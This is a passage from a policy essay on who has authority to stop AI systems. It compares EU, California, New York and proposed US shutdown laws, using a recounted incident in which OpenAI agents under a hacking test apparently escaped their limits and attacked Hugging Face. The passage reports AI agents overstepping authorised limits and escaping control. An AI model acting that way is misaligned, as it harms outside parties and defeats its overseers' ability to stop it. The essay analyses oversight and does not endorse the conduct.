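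Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had written to OpenAI a month earlier, on 10 August, to ask whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident and what it had done in response, according to Rep. Casar's office. OpenAI answered on 31 August by pointing to its published reports. Casar (2026) called this "insufficient", complained that the company had not released its logs, and noted that after the warnings of 27 June and 5 July "evaluations were allowed to continue". This is slightly too harsh about the second warning, because the tests were off for up to two days afterward, though that may have been only because the service crashed.

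Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reports that OpenAI told Casar and his colleague Doris Matsui it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. For now, people would still have to pause the activity. This was the most concrete part of OpenAI's answer and a reasonable one about future incidents, but Casar had also asked about past ones.

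Casar said OpenAI had not answered his question about who classified the models' risk before the test and how, "at what level, on what date, by whom". He said it had also not answered how often in the past year a model in internal use had gone beyond its authorised limits, or how many of those cases it had disclosed. Knowing how often this happened, an outsider could begin to judge whether the on-call staff's advice of 27 June was an isolated mistake or the usual response to an escape.

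Casar also objected to the limits on the METR investigation. Sen. Blumenthal wrote in a letter published by his office (2026) that OpenAI might have restricted an independent audit by dictating its terms. METR was more positive, writing that OpenAI had invited its investigators back twice to see more data, had been very forthcoming, and had set an excellent precedent. Both views can be right, because the investigators had generous access to the agents' records but no mandate to examine the employees' decisions.

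OpenAI could allow that examination without publicly naming anyone. It could give an outside investigator the messages and notes from 26 May, 27 June and 5 to 7 July, and publish the findings by role, such as "the on-call security engineer" or "the manager who approved the restart". Readers would then learn whether each of those people had the authority to stop the tests, and whether they knew they had it.

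## Laws and bills on who may stop an AI system

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers of the most capable models to plan for emergencies, but none requires them to name the person who may stop a model. UK banking rules go further by giving regulators the name of an executive for each part of the business. Since the attack on Hugging Face, American lawmakers have focused instead on government officials' power to order a shutdown.

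### Rules about people inside the organisation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an identified person. Article 26 requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, for example to screen job applicants or assess credit, to assign oversight to natural persons who have "the necessary competence, training and authority". An organisation therefore can't comply by naming a department. Other provisions require the system's maker to let the overseer halt it with a stop button or something similar, and the organisation using it to suspend it if there is reason to think it is dangerous.

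The Act covers authority and training, two of the conditions for fairly blaming someone who fails to stop a system. It also requires "necessary support" for the overseer, but it doesn't guarantee enough time to react or protection after a mistaken stop. Rafaela Vasquez, alone in Uber's test car, had authority and three weeks of training, so an arrangement like hers could satisfy much of the rule.

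When an AI system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Any one of them can therefore prevent action by declining to confirm, which is the voting rule that suits a default-stop arrangement.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

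Developers of the most capable general-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act. Most, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assign four responsibilities for "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from a model): overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the arrangements work.

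The code suggests roles for each. The owner, who also manages the response to serious incidents, could be the head of research or head of product. Support and monitoring should go to an executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer. This separation is sensible, but it leaves incident response to the executive who has the most to lose from a delay. A developer can correct that by also letting the risk officer stop a run, though this is not in the code.

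California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their internal governance and how they respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not specify who decides on a shutdown. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

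New York dropped a similar clause from its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law follows California's wording on internal governance. Because the original clause was about compliance, it would have given the state someone to question after an incident but would not have told engineers whom to call during one.

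| Law | What it requires inside the organisation | Type of requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained people with authority to oversee high-risk systems | Identified people | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Four responsibilities, with suggested executive posts | Defined roles | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| SB 53, California | A published framework covering incidents and governance | Process | In force |
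| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same as SB 53 | Process | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Officials who could order a stop

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The EU has given this decision to a committee, because the Commission's 27 members normally decide collectively, although they can delegate. Article 93 concerns models on the EU market and fits a released model much better than a test inside a company.

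On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department did something similar under a different law. It invoked export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that they were available again on 1 July. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

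Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July would set a standard. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off users, stop a model producing output or shut it down, after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement.

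The company would have to obey at once. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court. An order would have no expiry date, and defying one could cost the company $20 million a day.

The bill would also require companies to keep the technical means to do all this, but they would not have to decide which employee may use them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January.

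The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold would be a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

An order under this bill would begin as a provisional one lasting at most 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could issue the order without warning if the danger was too close. The secretary would need to set out the evidence in writing to replace the provisional order with a final one, which would last 90 days and be renewable. A company that applied for a hearing on the tenth day, the deadline, might wait until the fortieth for a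 decision, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

Under the bill, anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years. However, the bill's emergency section does not require a developer to decide beforehand who may stop a model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

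California may create its own shutdown power. On 18 November, Newsom announced recommendations from a four-person panel (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Under these proposals, state officials could order an immediate emergency shutdown when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut those systems down. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

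| Power | Who decides | Ground for a stop | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93, EU | European Commission | Breach of the Act or serious systemic risk | No fixed limit | Available since August 2026 |
| Export controls, US | Commerce Department | National security | 19 days for Anthropic | Used in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has occurred | No fixed limit | In committee |
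| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | In committee |
| California panel's proposal | State officials | Company refuses to contain a dangerous system | Undecided | No bill yet |

### Would any of them have covered Hugging Face?

Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that Lieu presented his bill as a remedy for AI that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". That describes the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the bill might not apply to them. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The agents were taking a test, and one of the models was unreleased.

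A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled once the agents escaped. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so a company would have a good counterargument. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, which may explain the poor fit. Lieu could fix it by excluding from the exception any test that affects someone else's computers.

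The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but a theft of data from one company would probably fall short of its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The secretary would have had to argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face might soon do something far worse. Under California's SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

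Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, which they identify as a general weakness. A developer may see its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) being stolen and never learn what the thief does with them. By the time the harm is clear, it may be too late to limit it.

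They propose a short list of events, including theft of weights and loss of the developer's control, that would trigger escalation whether or not anyone had been hurt. Public health has a precedent in the rule that a country must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to reporting but not to shutdown orders. Under its reporting rules, loss of control is enough to make an event a critical safety incident.

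Gomez and colleagues tested their own eight criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five incidents called for international escalation, two called for an alert and three called for neither. Their example of loss of control, an incident in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy, called for only an alert. Because the same team wrote and applied the criteria, the test can reveal gaps but can't show that other people would classify incidents the same way. It also doesn't establish who should receive the escalated warning and decide.

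### Settling the authority in advance

Researchers were asking for that decision before the incidents of 2026. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams described responses to a dangerous model already in use, ranging from restricting one user to shutting the model down. They wanted companies to define in advance who had the authority to choose among these responses, but didn't say how to divide it. Lieu's bill asks the government to consider a similar "graduated deployment-corrections framework" and doesn't say how to divide that authority either.

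A range of possible responses makes it easier to divide authority. An on-call engineer could have the right to suspend one account or pause one run, and a senior executive could decide whether to withdraw a model that millions of people use. The engineer's mistakes would do little harm and be easy to reverse, so she would need less protection and less deliberation.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for clear authority to take disruptive action. It draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents as the third most cost-effective priority. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit if the agenda is adopted. RAND, a research institute that employs other authors, used independent reviewers to try to offset this conflict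 of interest. But the companies would gain from selling audits and monitoring tools, and it's hard to see how a company would profit from clearer authority itself.

Frazier, who wrote his *Lawfare* article with Lisa Klaassen, also thinks lawmakers have left it unclear what a kill switch would shut off. The two House bills partly address his questions about who would use it and when. Both name an office and define a ground for using it, though the Kill Switch Act covers any "high-stakes context" without saying what that includes.

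The laws and bills are vaguer about what would be shut off. A company can easily stop the output of a model it runs, but hospitals or power companies may rely on that model. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials writing the rules would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and could require a plan to move such users to a backup or an earlier version. That work takes months, so a company would have to do it before any emergency, which TSB, for example, had not done.

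### One official as a single point of failure

Giving the decision to one cabinet secretary has the same weakness as giving it to one person inside a company. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in this direction, because its emergency section would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would consult an under secretary for AI security, but would have appointed that person and could overrule them.

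The secretary may issue an order but is never obliged to. A secretary who was badly informed, overcautious or close to the company could therefore leave a dangerous model running, and no other federal official could step in on the same ground. An acting secretary could stand in for one who was unreachable, but this problem is closer to the one on Piper Alpha, where the manager was present and gave no orders.

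The secretary also needs competent staff to interpret the evidence. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, criticises the bill for doing little to establish the office that would run the system.

The case for a single route is that companies would know whose orders to obey. In June the government used an export law to stop two models. If the bill had been in force, Commerce would have had to follow the new procedure to stop them on the ground of imminent catastrophe. It could still have used export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival, and a determined official might give one of those reasons instead.

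A better compromise would let either of two officials in different departments order a pause of a few days, and require one of them to justify anything longer. If one official failed to act, the other could, and the company would still face only one decision-maker on longer pauses.

A state could be another backup. The FRONTIER Act would restrict only federal officials' power to stop a model, and its limits on state law cover transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On that reading, California could keep a shutdown power but might lose the right to demand the reports that would help it decide when to use that power. Broadband Breakfast reports that an outline Trahan published on 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, but no revised bill text has followed.

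### Wrongful shutdowns

An official who stops a harmless model can do serious damage to its users and developer, and may be acting for political reasons. The two bills guard against this unevenly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to prove its case at a hearing, publish its final orders and lift an order once the danger had passed. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose up to 45 days of business to an order that no judge had examined. The Kill Switch Act would allow an immediate court challenge, but its orders could last indefinitely. Neither bill's shutdown provisions include compensation for mistaken orders.

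How long a shutdown order lasts matters because the cost grows each day. If a shutdown costs $10 million a day and would certainly prevent a $1 billion accident, it is worth ordering when its total cost is less than the chance of the accident multiplied by $1 billion. A one-day shutdown is therefore worth ordering if the chance of the accident exceeds 1%, and a 30-day shutdown if it exceeds 30%.

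| Length of shutdown | Cost | Chance of an accident that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $30 million | More than 3% |
| 45 days | $450 million | More than 45% |
| 90 days | $900 million | More than 90% |

On these invented figures, an official with weak evidence could reasonably order three days but not 45. The threshold would be much lower if the accident might kill people or could not be undone. A short first order still lets an official act on a suspicion while people find out whether it is right. A provisional order can last at most 45 days, and a secretary could choose a shorter one.

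Fear of wrongful shutdown orders may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. A developer that knows a report could lead to a shutdown has a reason to classify an incident as minor, as Uber's operators had a reason not to report colleagues who could lose their jobs. The Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring officials to consider voluntary disclosure of a violation when setting a fine, but that would not reassure a company that fears the shutdown order itself.

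### Orders that arrive too late

Officials can't order a stop until they know about the problem, and companies legally have days to report one. The table shows how different reporting deadlines would apply to the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June.

| Deadline | Source | Report due | Timing against the attack of 11–13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act | 12 July | During it |
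| 72 hours | RAISE Act | 30 June | 11 days before |
| 48 hours | California panel's proposal | 29 June | 12 days before |

The shorter deadlines would have left enough time to act, but only if the law had treated the alert as a reportable incident and OpenAI had recognised it as one. Its on-call staff thought the run did not need to stop. A clearer trigger for reporting would probably help more than a shorter deadline.

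Some failures happen too fast for any deadline to help. Knight Capital's faulty program did its damage in 45 minutes, less time than a secretary would need to consult two other officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. An order to the developer avoids the obstacles to cutting power that Colgan and colleagues described, but the developer's staff must carry it out.

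The bills are more useful after the first stop, when a company may wrongly believe that everything is off, as OpenAI did in July. The FRONTIER Act's orders would normally extend to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its output. The Kill Switch Act would have the government verify, by audit or inspection, that a company had complied. An outside authority could also prevent a restart, which is decided more slowly than an emergency stop. No outsider had a say when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

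California's panel designed its power for cases where a company refuses to act. Delay matters least in these cases, because officials have a definite refusal to respond to and the danger will usually last long enough for an order to help. This design leaves the first minutes of an incident to the company, the only party able to act then.

An official who needs to reach a developer quickly has to know whom to call. The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to give the government the name, email address and telephone number of the lead partner at its outside auditor. Its emergency section does not require the same details for the person at the developer who can stop the model, but one added sentence could require them.
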